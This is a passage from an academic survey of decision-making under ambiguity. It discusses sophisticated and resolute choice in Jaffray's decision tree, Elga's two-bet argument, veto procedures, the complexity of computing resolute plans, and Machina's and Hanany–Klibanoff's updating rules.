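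Siniscalchi uses the example to show that information can be valuable even without commitment. Seeing the signal is worth 10 to this agent, compared with 70 if she could commit to following it. But the example is uncomfortable for a defence of sophistication, because she accepts the information and then uses it to cut her chance of winning from 80% to 20%, whichever probability in her set is correct. She would also pay up to 60 for a machine that followed the signal for her, which is a strictly dominated strategy because she could follow it herself for free.

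Siniscalchi accepts that commitment problems can be severe enough for an agent to pay to avoid information, and considers this rational. The trade-off between information and commitment explains why the agent pays, but another feasible plan would still have left her better off in every state.

### One person's preferences over trees

Siniscalchi calls sophisticated choice *consistent planning* when the agent uses her earlier preferences to break later ties. Economists usually describe it as a game between a person's successive selves. He objects that this description abandons the idea of a single decision-maker. It also leaves open what it means for an individual to be sophisticated, since nobody can directly observe beliefs about future choices.

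His solution is to start from one set of preferences, held at the beginning, over whole decision trees. Take his two-stage problem with yellow paying 100, where the agent can take a safe option or wait to learn whether the ball is yellow. Suppose she ranks some simpler trees as follows:

- waiting with only the bet on black available later is better than the safe option;
- the safe option is better than waiting with only the bet on red available later;
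- waiting with both bets available is exactly as good as waiting with only the bet on red.

She would be glad to have the bet on black as her only later option, so she likes that bet. But having it available gains her nothing if she can also bet on red. We can therefore infer from her present preferences that she expects to choose red.

Siniscalchi measures later preferences in a similar way, using sure payments. Suppose that after heads in Jaffray's tree, the agent could choose only between a sure sum and the bet on black with its bonus. Before the toss, someone asks her whether this choice is as good as the sum alone or the bet alone. She says the sum if it is above 2, and the bet if the sum is below 2. She therefore expects to value the bet at 2 after heads. The same questions about the bet on red give 33.3. The method requires that her answers not depend on what she would get after tails,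 which is a form of separability. Siniscalchi notes that this method reveals what she expects to prefer, and that concluding she is right requires a further assumption.

Three conditions on her preferences then characterise consistent planning:

- *Sophistication*: removing options that she would strictly reject later makes a tree neither better nor worse.
- *Weak commitment*: if she will be indifferent among all her options at the next step, she values the tree as if she could choose among them now.
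- *Strategic rationality*: removing inferior options from the choice she faces now makes no difference.

If her preferences over trees are complete and transitive, they satisfy these conditions exactly when she considers every tree as good as the plan that consistent planning selects in it. Jaffray's tree is then worth 34.3 to her, the value of Down. If someone removed the bets on red after the toss, she would follow the matching plan and the tree would be worth 35.3, so she would pay up to 1 to have those bets removed. Siniscalchi thinks this also helps with policy questions, because a single person wants the option gone, even though she knows she will later miss it, and there is no need to weigh one self's welfare against another's.

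The sophistication condition covers only options the agent would strictly reject. If it also covered ties, she would have to treat options she will find equally good later as equally good now, much as in the substitution principle behind Seidenfeld's argument. Siniscalchi proves that, for a very broad class of preferences, extending the condition to ties restores the sure-thing principle and dynamic consistency.

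The derivation answers the objection that consistent planning makes sense only for a collection of selves. But it does not show that a consistent planner is rational, because none of the three conditions rules out a plan, such as Down, that another feasible plan strictly dominates.

### Dominated by which strategies?

In his reply to Al-Najjar and Weinstein, Siniscalchi says that rational preferences must at least be transitive and not lead to strictly dominated choices. He therefore agrees with them that naive choice is not rational, and calls it a form of bounded rationality because "unlike sophistication, it can lead to strictly dominated choices".

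Jaffray's tree is a counterexample to this claim if the comparison includes every feasible strategy, as Jaffray's definition of dominance does. But Siniscalchi does not count a plan as an option if the agent would not carry it out. On that view, the comparison should include only strategies the agent would carry out, and sophisticated and naive agents do differ.

| Agent and tree | Does a feasible strategy dominate the result? | Does an available strategy dominate it? |
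|---|---|---|
| Naive agent, looking costs 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Sophisticated agent, ignorance costs 1 | Yes | No |
| Sophisticated agent, Jaffray's tree | Yes | No |
| Naive agent, Jaffray's tree | No | No |

When looking costs 1, the naive agent could have taken the free bet on red or yellow and kept it, so her choice fails even the narrower standard. In Jaffray's tree, the sophisticated agent can either choose Down or move Up and bet on red, and neither strategy dominates the other. Siniscalchi can therefore consistently reject naive choice and accept sophisticated choice.

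A sophisticated agent will meet the narrower standard however strange her later preferences are. She picks the best available strategy by her present preferences, and as long as she prefers more money to less in every state, no available strategy can dominate it. For example, someone might prefer a bet on red to a bet on black today and know that tomorrow, for no reason and without learning anything, she will prefer black. She could pay today to make the bet on red binding, and no available strategy would dominate her choice. Most people would still think something was wrong with her preferences, but the narrower standard tests only whether she copes well with her changes of mind, not whether those changes are reasonable.

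### Two bets that guarantee a profit

Philosophers have had a similar argument about whether rational people can have imprecise beliefs. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, describes two bets on some proposition H, such as that it will rain tomorrow:

- Bet A loses 10 if H is true and wins 15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins 15 if H is true and loses 10 if it is false.

The agent decides whether to take Bet A and, immediately afterwards, whether to take Bet B. She knows from the start that she will be offered both bets, and her opinion about H does not change between the two decisions. Taking both guarantees a profit of 5, so refusing both leaves her worse off than taking both, whatever happens. Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational agent would take at least one of the bets.

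An agent with a single probability p for H will accept at least one of the two bets. Bet A has an expected payoff of 15 − 25p, which is positive if p is below 0.6, and Bet B has an expected payoff of 25p − 10, which is positive if p is above 0.4. Every value of p meets at least one of these conditions. But suppose the agent's probability for H ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. Many theories of imprecise belief would then permit her to refuse Bet A, because some of her probabilities are above 0.6, and to refuse Bet B, because some are below 0.4.

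Elga considers several ways to rule this out. The agent could bet as if her probability were the midpoint of the range, 0.45, but then she would have exact betting odds, and there would be little reason to deny that she has an exact probability. Her range could narrow when she refuses Bet A, but refusing a bet gives her no evidence about the rain. She could plan to accept Bet B, or one could say that each refusal is rational but the sequence is not. Elga rejects the last two proposals by imagining Sally, who cares only about money. Bet B offers Sally the same possible payoffs whether she has refused Bet A or was never offered it. Elga concludes that the same choices must be rational for her in both cases.

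This appeals to separability, which also leads Jaffray's agent to abandon the matching plan. After the coin lands heads, whether she had planned to bet on black doesn't affect what the bets on red and black pay. So if past plans and refusals are irrelevant for Sally, they are also irrelevant for Jaffray's agent.

Elga originally included maxmin expected utility among the theories that permit an agent to refuse both bets, but *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (Elga 2012) withdraws this for an agent who looks ahead. If she refuses Bet A, she will also refuse Bet B, whose lowest expected payoff is −7.5, and end with nothing. If she accepts Bet A, she will also accept Bet B, because together they guarantee 5, while Bet A alone has a lowest expected payoff of −5. She therefore takes both, since 5 is better than nothing. Sahlin and Weirich also defend the maxmin rule against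 Elga in *Unsharp sharpness*, and Elga credits them with finding the error independently.

Looking ahead helps the maxmin agent with Elga's two bets but hurts her in Jaffray's tree. She learns nothing between Elga's bets, so her ranking of the possible totals stays the same, and the choice she foresees is the one she wants now. In Jaffray's tree, seeing the coin changes her ranking. His tree is therefore a stronger objection to the maxmin rule than Elga's bets are. Elga himself notes that the rule sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information, which "some find surprising or counterintuitive".

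Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, questions whether the better strategy was open to the agent. Under the usual dominance principle, a rational agent never chooses an option when another option in the same choice is better whatever happens. But Elga's agent never chooses between taking both bets and refusing both, because she can only take or refuse Bet A at first, and only take or refuse Bet B later. Rationality also does not require her to be able to bind herself to a sequence of actions in advance.

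Chandler suggests a weaker premise, which applies only if the agent is certain she will choose rationally later, knows her own beliefs, expects her opinion of H to stay the same, and knows she will remember her first decision. Agents who follow the maxmin rule satisfy this premise, but agents who follow certain more permissive rules do not, including one that allows any option with the highest expected utility under at least one probability in the agent's set.

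That permissive rule can also lead to Down in Jaffray's tree. It allows the bet on red after heads, where that bet is best if the urn has few black balls, and after tails, where it is best if the urn has few yellow ones. An agent who expects to bet on red in either case prefers Down to Up under every probability, by 34.3 to 33.3. She therefore chooses a dominated strategy even though she is not averse to ambiguity.

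### Where the mistake would have to be

Chandler's point about dominance applies to Jaffray's agent, who never faces a single choice between Down and the matching plan. If she is going to bet on red after moving Up, then Down is worth more to her, and she could think otherwise only by being wrong about her own behaviour. To follow the matching plan after the toss, she would have to take a bet worth 2 to her instead of one worth 33.3. It is hard to say whether her mistake is choosing Down or betting on red after the toss.

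Defenders can also compare the agent with a smoker who is trying to quit and pays to have her cigarettes locked away. The smoker could have kept the money and simply not smoked, yet few people would call her irrational. Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that commitment makes sense for the smoker, because an addiction is a physical constraint that she cannot remove by thinking. They also accept it in games, where it can influence an opponent. But Jaffray's agent has neither an addiction nor an opponent. They see ambiguity aversion as part of a model that the agent built to help her think about uncertainty, and she can change the model if it makes her pay to avoid evidence.

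Siniscalchi answers that the agent's preferences matter, not the model a theorist uses to represent them. He assumes that she has already reconsidered her preferences and decided to keep them, and he sees no useful way to separate acceptable urges from unacceptable ones, since processes in the brain produce both. Al-Najjar and Weinstein predict that sophisticated people would give up ambiguity aversion once they noticed their inconsistency. Siniscalchi thinks that in predicting this they express their own taste for dynamic consistency. There is little evidence to settle the matter. Ellsberg's colleagues often kept their preferences after thinking them over, but they were considering single bets, not decision trees in which those preferences would cost them money.

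The two sides also disagree about where the preferences come from. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think that people learn to distrust unknown odds because in ordinary life someone else may have set them, and then wrongly apply this habit to an urn that nobody can rig. Siniscalchi doubts that a misapplied habit could explain results from so many experiments in different countries, some of which tried to control for it.

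The critics' best argument is that the agent's uncertainty about the urn does not justify the loss. She knows that the matching plan would pay 1 more than Down however many balls are black. All her preferences concern the same prizes, and the toss does not change her beliefs about the colours. The only obstacle to the better plan is her preference for red after the toss, which she can foresee and examine before it leads to any loss.

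One can accept this criticism without accepting that a rational agent needs a precise probability for everything. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's *Rejoinder* (2009) credits the pioneers of the field with highlighting important weaknesses in the foundations of economics, where the standard theory does not explain what makes beliefs reasonable. *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity* (2009) agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that theories of ambiguity aversion have not shown Ellsberg's choices to be rational, but proposes that people facing ambiguity should aim for robust choices instead of avoiding ambiguity. On this view, a person's preferences can reasonably depend on which options she has.

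Siniscalchi's defence is strongest for the decision to move Down. If the agent will certainly bet on red after the toss, even a critic should advise her to move Down, because she prefers the outcome she can expect from it to the one she can expect otherwise. But the defence depends on her later preference being fixed. Jaffray regards sophisticated choice as game theory's recommendation for selves who do not cooperate, and he questions whether they have to behave that way. They belong to the same person, share some of her interests and cannot hide their intentions from one another, so they may be able to do better by cooperating.

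## Keeping to a plan: resolute choice and how to compute it

In Jaffray's tree, a resolute agent moves Up and, if the coin lands heads, bets on black as planned. She does this even though she now values the bet on black at 2 and the bet on red at 33.3. She therefore carries out the matching plan, which no other strategy dominates.

Having the later selves obey the first is only one form of what McClennen's 1990 book calls "a cooperative arrangement between his present self and his relevant future selves". Jaffray proposes procedures for reaching compromises that also reflect what the later selves want. He assumes that the selves' main shared goal is to avoid a dominated strategy.

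### Acting against a present preference

Resolute choice violates separability, which Jaffray shows by changing the tree. The bets after heads stay the same, but a bet on black replaces the bet on yellow after tails, and Down pays nothing. Betting on black both times is now worth 2 at the start, because nothing offsets the risk that the urn has few black balls. Betting on red both times is worth 33.3, and betting on black after one result and red after the other is worth 17.7. After heads, a resolute agent therefore bets on black in the original tree and on red in the changed one, although she faces the same two bets in both.

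This makes it hard to say what she prefers after heads, since economists usually infer preferences from choices. Kikuti, Cozman and Shirota Filho (2010), in *Sequential decision making with partially ordered preferences*, count this as a problem for resolute choice. Jaffray deals with it by separating preference from choice. Her preference after heads is what she would choose if that were her only decision, so it is red in both trees. What she does in the full tree also depends on her willingness to cooperate. Her preferences are then separable even though her behaviour is not. Jaffray admits that the hypothetical decision used to define her preference is somewhat arbitrary.

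### Why a later self should comply

The main objection to resolute choice is that a later self has no reason to follow the plan. Once the coin has landed heads, the agent prefers to bet on red, and nothing prevents her from doing so. Karni and Safra (1989) treat the selves as players in a game, in which sophisticated choice is stable because no self can gain by being the only one to depart from it.

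Jaffray replies that the selves of one person differ from ordinary players because they cannot hide their intentions, so they cannot bluff or betray one another. In his 1999 paper, a self is the part of the agent's present mind that looks after the future person's interests, rather than the future person, so the selves can confer before the first move.

Openness removes the fear of being deceived, but it gives the later selves no reason to make a sacrifice. Jaffray concedes that the self after heads may not care what happens after tails, but he argues that all the selves who might exist at the same date should jointly reject a dominated strategy. In the running example, their values are as follows, where "the red plan" means Up and then red after either toss.

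| Strategy | Value at the start | Value after heads | Value after tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching plan | 35.3 | 2 | 2 |
| Down | 34.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Red plan | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

Both later selves have reason to reject Down, since each ranks it last of the three. But they would replace it with the red plan, which, like the matching plan, is undominated. Only the first self prefers the matching plan to the red plan, so a shared wish to avoid dominated strategies does not justify asking the later selves to carry out the matching plan.

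Jaffray also considers a stricter shared goal, *imprecise stochastic dominance*. One plan dominates another if, under every probability in the agent's set, it has at least as high a chance of paying any given amount or more, and in some case a higher chance. Whatever the urn contains, the matching plan pays 102 with chance 1/3 and 2 otherwise, while the red plan pays 100 with chance 1/3 and 0 otherwise. Selves who confer before the toss and adopt this goal should therefore reject the red plan too. A self who has already seen heads can still object that she no longer knows her chance of winning with black to be 1/3.

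### Generating undominated strategies

If the first self dictates, the agent follows the strategy she values most at the start. Jaffray's other procedures begin with a collection of undominated strategies. To find each strategy, he gives every state a positive weight, treats the weights as probabilities and picks the strategy with the highest expected payoff. Backward induction finds this strategy, as it does for any agent who maximises expected utility. Because every weight is positive, no other strategy can dominate it, even by paying more in only some states and the same in the rest. The weights need not match the agent's beliefs, and different weights can produce different strategies.

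With equal weights on heads and tails, the running example gives these results:

| Weights on red, black and yellow | Best bet after heads | Best bet after tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Black: 35.3 against 33.3 | Yellow: 35.3 against 33.3 |
| 1/3, 4/9, 2/9 | Black: 46.4 against 33.3 | Red: 33.3 against 24.2 |
| 1/3, 2/9, 4/9 | Red: 33.3 against 24.2 | Yellow: 46.4 against 33.3 |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | Red: 50 against 27 | Red: 50 against 27 |

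The first row gives the matching plan, the last gives the red plan, and the two middle rows give mixed plans. No weights produce Down, because its expected payoff is always 1 lower than the matching plan's. The red plan appears only under weights that don't correspond to any possible urn, because its expected payoff is 2 lower than the matching plan's for every possible urn. Jaffray notes that this method can miss some undominated strategies, which other methods can find.

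### Justifiable choice

The least demanding form of cooperation is *justifiable choice*. Each self promises only to choose moves that belong to at least one undominated strategy. The agent removes all other moves from the tree and then uses backward induction on what remains.

In the running example, this removes only Down. The agent moves Up and bets on red after either toss. She avoids a dominated strategy, but the first self values the outcome at 33.3, less than the 34.3 she would have got from Down.

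Under justifiable choice, the agent also never pays to return to an earlier position in the tree. If she refuses to pay, she has the same opportunities and keeps the fee, so no undominated strategy includes the payment. For the same reason, she never pays to avoid information.

But each move can belong to some undominated strategy even when the moves together form a dominated one. Jaffray's Example 2 shows this with eight elementary events and a Choquet agent who updates by the generalised Bayesian rule. She chooses between two moves, learns something, and then chooses between two options. Four strategies, each optimal under some set of weights, together use every move in the tree, so justifiable choice removes none of them. Working backwards, she ends up with a dominated strategy that combines an option from one of these four strategies with an option from another.

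Adding a stage to the running example has the same effect. Suppose that after moving Down, the agent sees the toss of a second fair coin, independent of the first coin and the urn. She can then keep the matching bet with its bonus of 1, or exchange it for a bet that pays 110 if the ball is black and 10 otherwise. The new bet is worth 10 to her, so she keeps the matching bet however the second coin lands, and Down is still worth 34.3.

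One plan is to move Down, keep the matching bet if the second coin lands heads and exchange it if it lands tails. Any strategy that dominated this plan would also have to exchange after tails, because nothing else pays 110, so it could differ only by exchanging after heads too. That would pay 10 instead of 101 if the second coin landed heads, the first landed tails and the ball was yellow. The plan is therefore undominated, and so is the reverse plan, which exchanges after heads and keeps after tails. Together, the two plans use every move on the Down side, so justifiable choice removes none of those moves. The agent moves Down and keeps the matching bet whichever way the second coin lands, although the matching plan would pay 1 more in every state.

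### Cooperation and vetoes

To prevent such combinations, the selves must consider whole strategies instead of separate moves. In Jaffray's procedure for *unlimited cooperation*, the self at each final decision point marks her favourite continuation among the generated strategies. One step earlier, the agent considers only generated strategies that contain at least one marked continuation, and picks the one she prefers at that point. She repeats this step back to the start. Selves whose favourites are not part of the chosen strategy must follow it, however much they dislike it.

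The result is always undominated, but it may not be the plan the first self likes best. In the running example, both later selves mark red. The matching plan contains neither marked bet, so the procedure excludes it and selects the red plan. If the adviser had generated strategies only from possible compositions of the urn, the red plan would be missing too, and the agent would have to choose one of the mixed plans, worth 17.7 at the start.

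Jaffray thinks it unrealistic to expect unlimited sacrifice. Under *limited cooperation*, each self accepts a continuation only if its value is within some tolerance t of the best one she knows she can get. The matching plan requires the agent to accept 2 after heads when she could have 33.3, so t must be at least 31.3. Meeting this requirement is not enough in the 1998 procedure, because the procedure then continues as it does under unlimited cooperation and still considers only strategies with a marked continuation.

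The *simple veto process* of 1999 does not have this restriction:

1. Generate a set of undominated strategies, label each one, and remove every move that belongs to none of them.
2. At each of the last decision points, find the value of the best labelled continuation, and veto every strategy whose continuation falls short of it by more than t.
3. Move back one stage and repeat with the strategies that remain.
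4. At the start, choose the best remaining strategy. If none remains, cooperation has failed.

Suppose the agent has labelled all four strategies that begin with Up. If t is at least 31.3, no self vetoes a strategy, and the first self picks the matching plan. If t is smaller, the self after heads vetoes both strategies that bet on black, and the self after tails vetoes both that bet on yellow, so only the red plan remains. If the selves have adopted the stricter goal of avoiding imprecise stochastic dominance, the red plan is excluded from the start. In that case, when t is below 31.3, no strategy remains and cooperation fails.

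The *strong veto process* requires less computation. For each available move, a self keeps only the best continuation, and only if its value is within the tolerance of the best overall. In the running example, each bet after the toss has only one continuation, so the two processes give the same result unless t is exactly 31.3. In a longer tree, the strong process may discard a strategy that every self would have tolerated.

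In both processes, the outcome depends on which strategies the adviser proposes. If the agent generates only one strategy, using equal weights, she gets the matching plan. No self vetoes it, even if t is 0, because each self compares it only with other labelled strategies. But she can still bet on red after heads, and omitting that bet from the list does not make her more willing to give it up.

A sacrifice of 31.3 to avoid a sure loss of 1 seems excessive, but the sacrifice shrinks as the bonus on the bets grows. If the bonus is a on Down and b on the bets on black and yellow, the later self gives up 33.3 − b in value by following the matching plan, whereas choosing Down loses b − a in every state. In the earlier case with a = 0.1 and b = 33, she has to give up only 0.3 after the toss to avoid a sure loss of 32.9. If she follows the matching plan whenever the sacrifice is at most t, and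 otherwise chooses as a sophisticated agent, her sure loss in this tree is always below 33.3 − t. Limited cooperation is therefore most plausible where sophisticated choice would lead to the largest sure losses.

A compromise between the agent's earlier and later preferences can still select a dominated strategy unless such strategies are excluded. *Sequential Decision Making with Rank Dependent Utility* (Jeantet, Perny and Spanjaard, 2012) uses minimax regret to balance a strategy's value at the start against the temptation to abandon it later, for agents who know the probabilities but distort them when weighting outcomes. A similar rule for Jaffray's tree would score each strategy by its largest shortfall from the best continuation at any decision point it reaches, and choose the strategy with the lowest score. The matching plan scores 31.3 because of the sacrifice after the toss. The red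 plan scores 2 and Down scores 1, both because of shortfalls at the start, so the rule selects Down even though it is dominated.

### Learning and insurance under a dictating first self

If the first self dictates, she has to decide in advance how to respond to anything she might learn. Jaffray and Jeleva ask whether such an agent still uses information sensibly, given that observations can dilate her beliefs. Their agent uses the Hurwicz criterion, with weight α on the lowest expected utility.

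An urn contains a proportion of red balls equal to either p⁻ or p⁺, and the agent does not know which. She will see n draws, with replacement, and can then pay a stake m to win M if the next ball is red. The bet has a positive expected gain only if the proportion is p⁺. Before the draws, she decides how many red balls she would have to see in order to bet. Planning to bet after k red balls raises her initial valuation if

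(1 − α) × P⁺(k) × (p⁺M − m) > α × P⁻(k) × (m − p⁻M),

where P⁺(k) and P⁻(k) are the chances of drawing k red balls under the two proportions. The left side is the weighted gain if the proportion is high, and the right side is the weighted loss if it is low.

For example, let the proportions be 0.3 and 0.7, the stake 50 and the prize 100. An agent with α = 0.9 bets if at least n/2 + 1.3 of the balls are red, which means 7 out of 10 or 502 out of 1,000. With α = 0.1, she needs only 4 out of 10 or 499 out of 1,000. The two agents differ considerably after a small sample but hardly at all after a large one. Jaffray and Jeleva point out that the formula closely resembles a Bayesian one. In it, α plays the same role as a Bayesian's prior probability that the proportion is low.

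This reassurance does not apply to the maxmin agent, for whom α = 1. Any plan to bet has a negative expected payoff if the proportion is low, so she plans never to bet, even if a million draws all come up red. She would do no better by waiting to decide, as long as she still treated both proportions as possible after the draws.

Jaffray and Jeleva also ask how often a resolute agent's choices would depend on payoffs from branches she can no longer reach. In their example, a person with wealth of 1,000,000 may lose 40,000 in each of two periods, with a probability between 0.01 and 0.7. Her insurance for the first period has a deductible. In the second, she can buy full cover for 4,000. If she had no loss in the first period, the deductible she would have paid seems irrelevant to whether she should now buy cover.

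| Weight on the worst case, α | Does she buy cover after a period without loss? |
|---|---|
| Below 0.22 | No |
| 0.22 to 0.29 | Only if the earlier deductible was high |
| 0.29 to 0.33 | Only if the earlier deductible was low or high, not in between |
| Above 0.33 | Yes |

The deductible affects her choice only for a narrow range of α. Jaffray and Jeleva conclude that such effects are limited and do not seem to produce counterintuitive decisions, though they examine only one kind of problem. They also argue that a defence of separability has to appeal to some idea of rationality other than avoiding dominated strategies, because a first self that dictates later choices avoids them too.

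### The cost of finding a plan

Resolute choice is harder to compute than sophisticated choice. A tree in which five choices between two options alternate with five chance events that each have two outcomes has 2,047 nodes. Backward induction processes each node once, but the tree has 2³¹ strategies, more than two billion. *Normal Form Backward Induction for Decision Trees with Coherent Lower Previsions* (2011) calls the number of strategies in larger problems "gargantuan". Kikuti and colleagues reject resolute choice because they think an agent with limited resources cannot in general compare every strategy.

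In *Resolute Choice in Sequential Decision Problems with Multiple Priors* (2011), Fargier, Jeantet and Spanjaard prove that even finding the lowest expected utility of a single strategy, which is how a maxmin agent values it, is *NP-hard*. A fast general method for doing this would also give fast methods for a large class of problems that have no known fast method. Their example is almost the same as Jaffray's tree without Down, but it gives the red bet a slightly smaller prize instead of adding bonuses to the other bets.

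The proof uses one of these problems, 3-SAT. It gives a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three statements to hold, such as "x is true" or "y is false". The problem is to decide whether some assignment of truth values satisfies every clause. Fargier and colleagues turn the list into a bet:

1. Each variable becomes an event whose probability can be anything from 0 to 1.
2. A chance device selects one of the clauses, each with equal probability.
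3. The bet pays 1 if all three statements in the selected clause fail, and 0 otherwise.

If some assignment satisfies every clause, the corresponding probabilities of 0 and 1 make the bet worthless, so its lowest expected value is 0. If no assignment does, the lowest value is above 0. Anyone who could always calculate the lowest value quickly could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

The difficulty arises because the same unknown event matters on several branches, so a probability that is worst on one branch may be good on another. This also lets Jaffray's agent hedge. Backward induction finds the maxmin agent's best strategy if the probabilities at each chance node can vary independently of those at other nodes. But in Jaffray's tree, such independence would let the urn's composition depend on the coin, and the matching plan would be worth only 2 at the start.

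For trees with linked probabilities, Fargier and colleagues use a two-phase method. The agent first works backwards, discarding a continuation only if another does at least as well under every probability and better under some. At the start of the tree, she then calculates the lowest expected utility of each remaining strategy and picks the strategy for which it is highest. In Jaffray's tree, she keeps both bets after heads, because black with its bonus is better if the urn has more than 28 black balls and red is better otherwise. She also keeps both bets after tails. At the start, she discards Down and the red plan, which are worse than the matching plan under every composition. The matching plan and the two mixed plans remain, with lowest expected payoffs of 35.3, 17.7 and 17.7, so she chooses the matching plan, which she still has to carry out after the toss.

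Fargier and colleagues tested both methods on random trees, on an ordinary desktop computer of the time. When the probabilities could vary independently, backward induction solved trees with about two million nodes in 43 seconds. When the probabilities were linked, even trees with 2,047 nodes could be difficult to solve.

| Uncertain variables | Width of probability ranges | Average time for 2,047 nodes |
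|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01 | 1 second |
| 5 | 0.1 | 3.5 seconds |
| 5 | 0.5 | Some runs exceeded 1,000 seconds |
| 11 | 0.01 | 409 seconds |
| 11 | 0.1 | Some runs exceeded 1,000 seconds |

Wider ranges slow the method because they leave more strategies undefeated. At this size, an average of 3 remained at the start when the ranges were 0.01 wide, and more than 300 when they were 0.5 wide. Fargier and colleagues did not require any events in these tests to be independent, as the coin and the urn are in Jaffray's tree, because this would have added equations that their software could not safely handle.

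Results for other decision rules are similar. *On the Complexity of Decision Making in Possibilistic Decision Trees* (2012) reports that finding the best strategy for a Choquet agent is NP-hard in general, and proves the same for a version that replaces probabilities with degrees of possibility. Jaffray and Jeleva cite Jaffray and Nielsen's *Dynamic Decision Making without Expected Utility* (2006) as evidence that resolute choice can still be used in practice.

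Allowing the agent to randomise can make the best plan easier to compute. In *Complexity of Solving Decision Trees with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utility*, Gilbert and Spanjaard (2017) study a generalisation of expected utility that compares options in pairs instead of giving each its own score. Under this model, finding the best plan is NP-hard if the plan must specify a definite move at every decision point, but takes only polynomial time if the plan can leave some moves to chance.

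## Changing how beliefs respond to information

A resolute agent bets on black after heads although she would rather bet on red. She would not have to resist that preference if her preferences after the toss agreed with her plan. Some theorists make them agree by letting her later preferences depend on branches she can no longer reach, which makes her willing to carry out the matching plan in Jaffray's tree. Others restrict the beliefs she may start with, so that she plans from the beginning to move Up and bet on red. No strategy dominates either plan, but both approaches require her to hold beliefs about the urn that are hard to defend.

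### Machina's case for letting past branches count

In 1989, Mark Machina objected to a common test of agents who violate expected utility. The test assumes that at each decision point the agent "snips" off the parts of the tree she can no longer reach and applies her original preferences to what remains. This suits someone who evaluates each event separately. But if the payoff in one event affects how she ranks payoffs in another, Machina saw no reason for that effect to stop once she learns which event occurred.

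In his best-known example, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose one herself. Abigail wins the toss. If the mother now ignored the toss, she would be back where she started and would want to toss again. Instead she gives Abigail the treat, because Benjamin has had his chance. Her choice seems sensible, even though it depends on a branch that did not occur.

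Machina proposes keeping the planned payoffs on the other branches instead of snipping those branches off. The agent then ranks each remaining option by how her initial preferences rank the whole plan that includes it. Jaffray's agent therefore bets on black after heads, provided she had planned to bet on yellow after tails.

The comparison with the mother is imperfect. Benjamin's lost chance matters to her because it made the procedure fair, whereas the bet on yellow mattered to Jaffray's agent because it protected her against an urn with few black balls, which it no longer does after heads. Machina would reply that the agent did bear that risk, and that a risk she has borne does not become irrelevant just because it did not materialize.

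His rule also makes her value other bets in odd ways. Suppose there are no bonuses and, after heads, someone unexpectedly offers her a bet on black.

| Prize if the ball is black | Equally good sure sum after heads |
|---|---|
| 50 | 33.3 |
| 100 | 66.7 |
| 150 | 66.7 |

For prizes up to 100, she values the bet as if all 60 balls of unknown colour were black. The bet on yellow that she can no longer win still counts in her calculation, so the worst urn for the whole plan is one without yellow balls. Above 100, the bet on black outweighs the bet on yellow, so the worst urn is one without black balls and a larger prize adds nothing. No maxmin agent could value bets this way after the toss, because a maxmin agent would have to value a prize of 150 three times as highly as a prize of 50.

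### Hanany and Klibanoff's updating rules

In *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, Hanany and Klibanoff (2007) keep the agent's preferences in the maxmin family. She updates only some of the probabilities in her set by Bayes' rule and drops the others.

They require only that the plan she chose remain at least as good as any feasible plan with the same payoffs on the branches that did not occur. Of the rules that meet this condition, one keeps as many probabilities as possible:

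1. List the feasible plans that agree with the chosen plan on the branches that did not occur.
2. Find the probabilities in the original set under which the chosen plan does at least as well as every plan on the list.
3. Update these probabilities and find the lowest expected utility that any of them gives the chosen plan.
4. Keep every probability in the original set that, once updated, gives the chosen plan at least this much.

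In Jaffray's tree with e = 1, the chosen plan is the matching plan. If the coin lands heads, its only rival on the list, apart from random mixtures of the two, is to bet on red after heads and yellow after tails. Let p be the chance of black. The matching plan does at least as well if

2 + 100p ≥ 33.3, or p ≥ 0.313.

Its lowest expected payoff after heads under these probabilities is 33.3, so step 4 keeps exactly the compositions in which the chance of black is at least 0.313, or 28.2 of the 90 balls. After tails, the same calculation keeps the compositions in which the chance of yellow is at least 0.313, which means at most 31.8 balls are black.

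The bet with the bonus is now worth 33.3 after either toss, the same as the bet on red, so she is indifferent between them and willing to carry out the matching plan. Hanany and Klibanoff's condition also allows her to drop more compositions. If, after heads, she keeps only those with at least 30 black balls, the bet on black is worth 35.3 and she strictly prefers it.

The toss has nothing to do with the urn, yet she dismisses urns with few black balls because the coin landed heads, and would have dismissed urns with few yellow balls if it had landed tails. She could respond to both results in the same way by keeping only urns with 29, 30 or 31 black balls. But then she would know before the toss that either result would make her almost certain of the urn's composition. This is the reverse of dilation, and the toss gives her no evidence for it.

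A larger bonus requires a smaller change in her beliefs. If the bets on black and yellow carry a bonus of b, she has to drop compositions in which the relevant colour has a chance below 1/3 − b/100. With a bonus of 33, she drops only the urn with no balls of that colour. The distortion is therefore smallest when a sophisticated agent could suffer the largest sure loss.

Her beliefs also depend on what she would have done after tails. In the changed tree from the discussion of resolute choice, a bet on black replaces the bet on yellow after tails and Down pays nothing, so her best plan is to bet on red after either toss. That plan has the same expected payoff after heads under every composition of the urn, so the rule keeps them all. She sees heads and faces the same two bets, as in Jaffray's tree, but ends up with different beliefs about the urn.

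Hanany and Klibanoff prove that no rule of this kind can avoid such dependence on the feasible plans. Siniscalchi's two-stage problem illustrates why. At the start, the agent wants to bet on red if yellow pays nothing and on black if yellow pays 100. If she always assumed that the urn holds 30 black balls, she would be indifferent between red and black, so both choices would be acceptable.

Hanany and Klibanoff rule out this solution by adding a third option. With the 90-ball urn, this option could pay 53 whether the ball is red or black. Adding it does not change her best plan in either version. But to follow that plan after learning that the ball is not yellow, she must value a bet on red at 53 or more in one version and a bet on black at 53 or more in the other. She must therefore believe there are at most 26 black balls in one version and at least 34 in the other.

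No rule within the maxmin family can meet stronger requirements. For example, no such rule can always preserve the agent's whole initial ranking of the feasible plans that agree on the other branches, as Machina's rule does outside that family. No maxmin rule can guarantee that every strict preference for the chosen plan stays strict, either.

Hanany and Klibanoff's *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* (2009) extends the approach to ambiguity-averse preferences more generally and to models based on regret. In *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs* (2011), Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom provide what they describe as easy-to-implement algorithms for the maxmin case.

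### The sunk-cost objection

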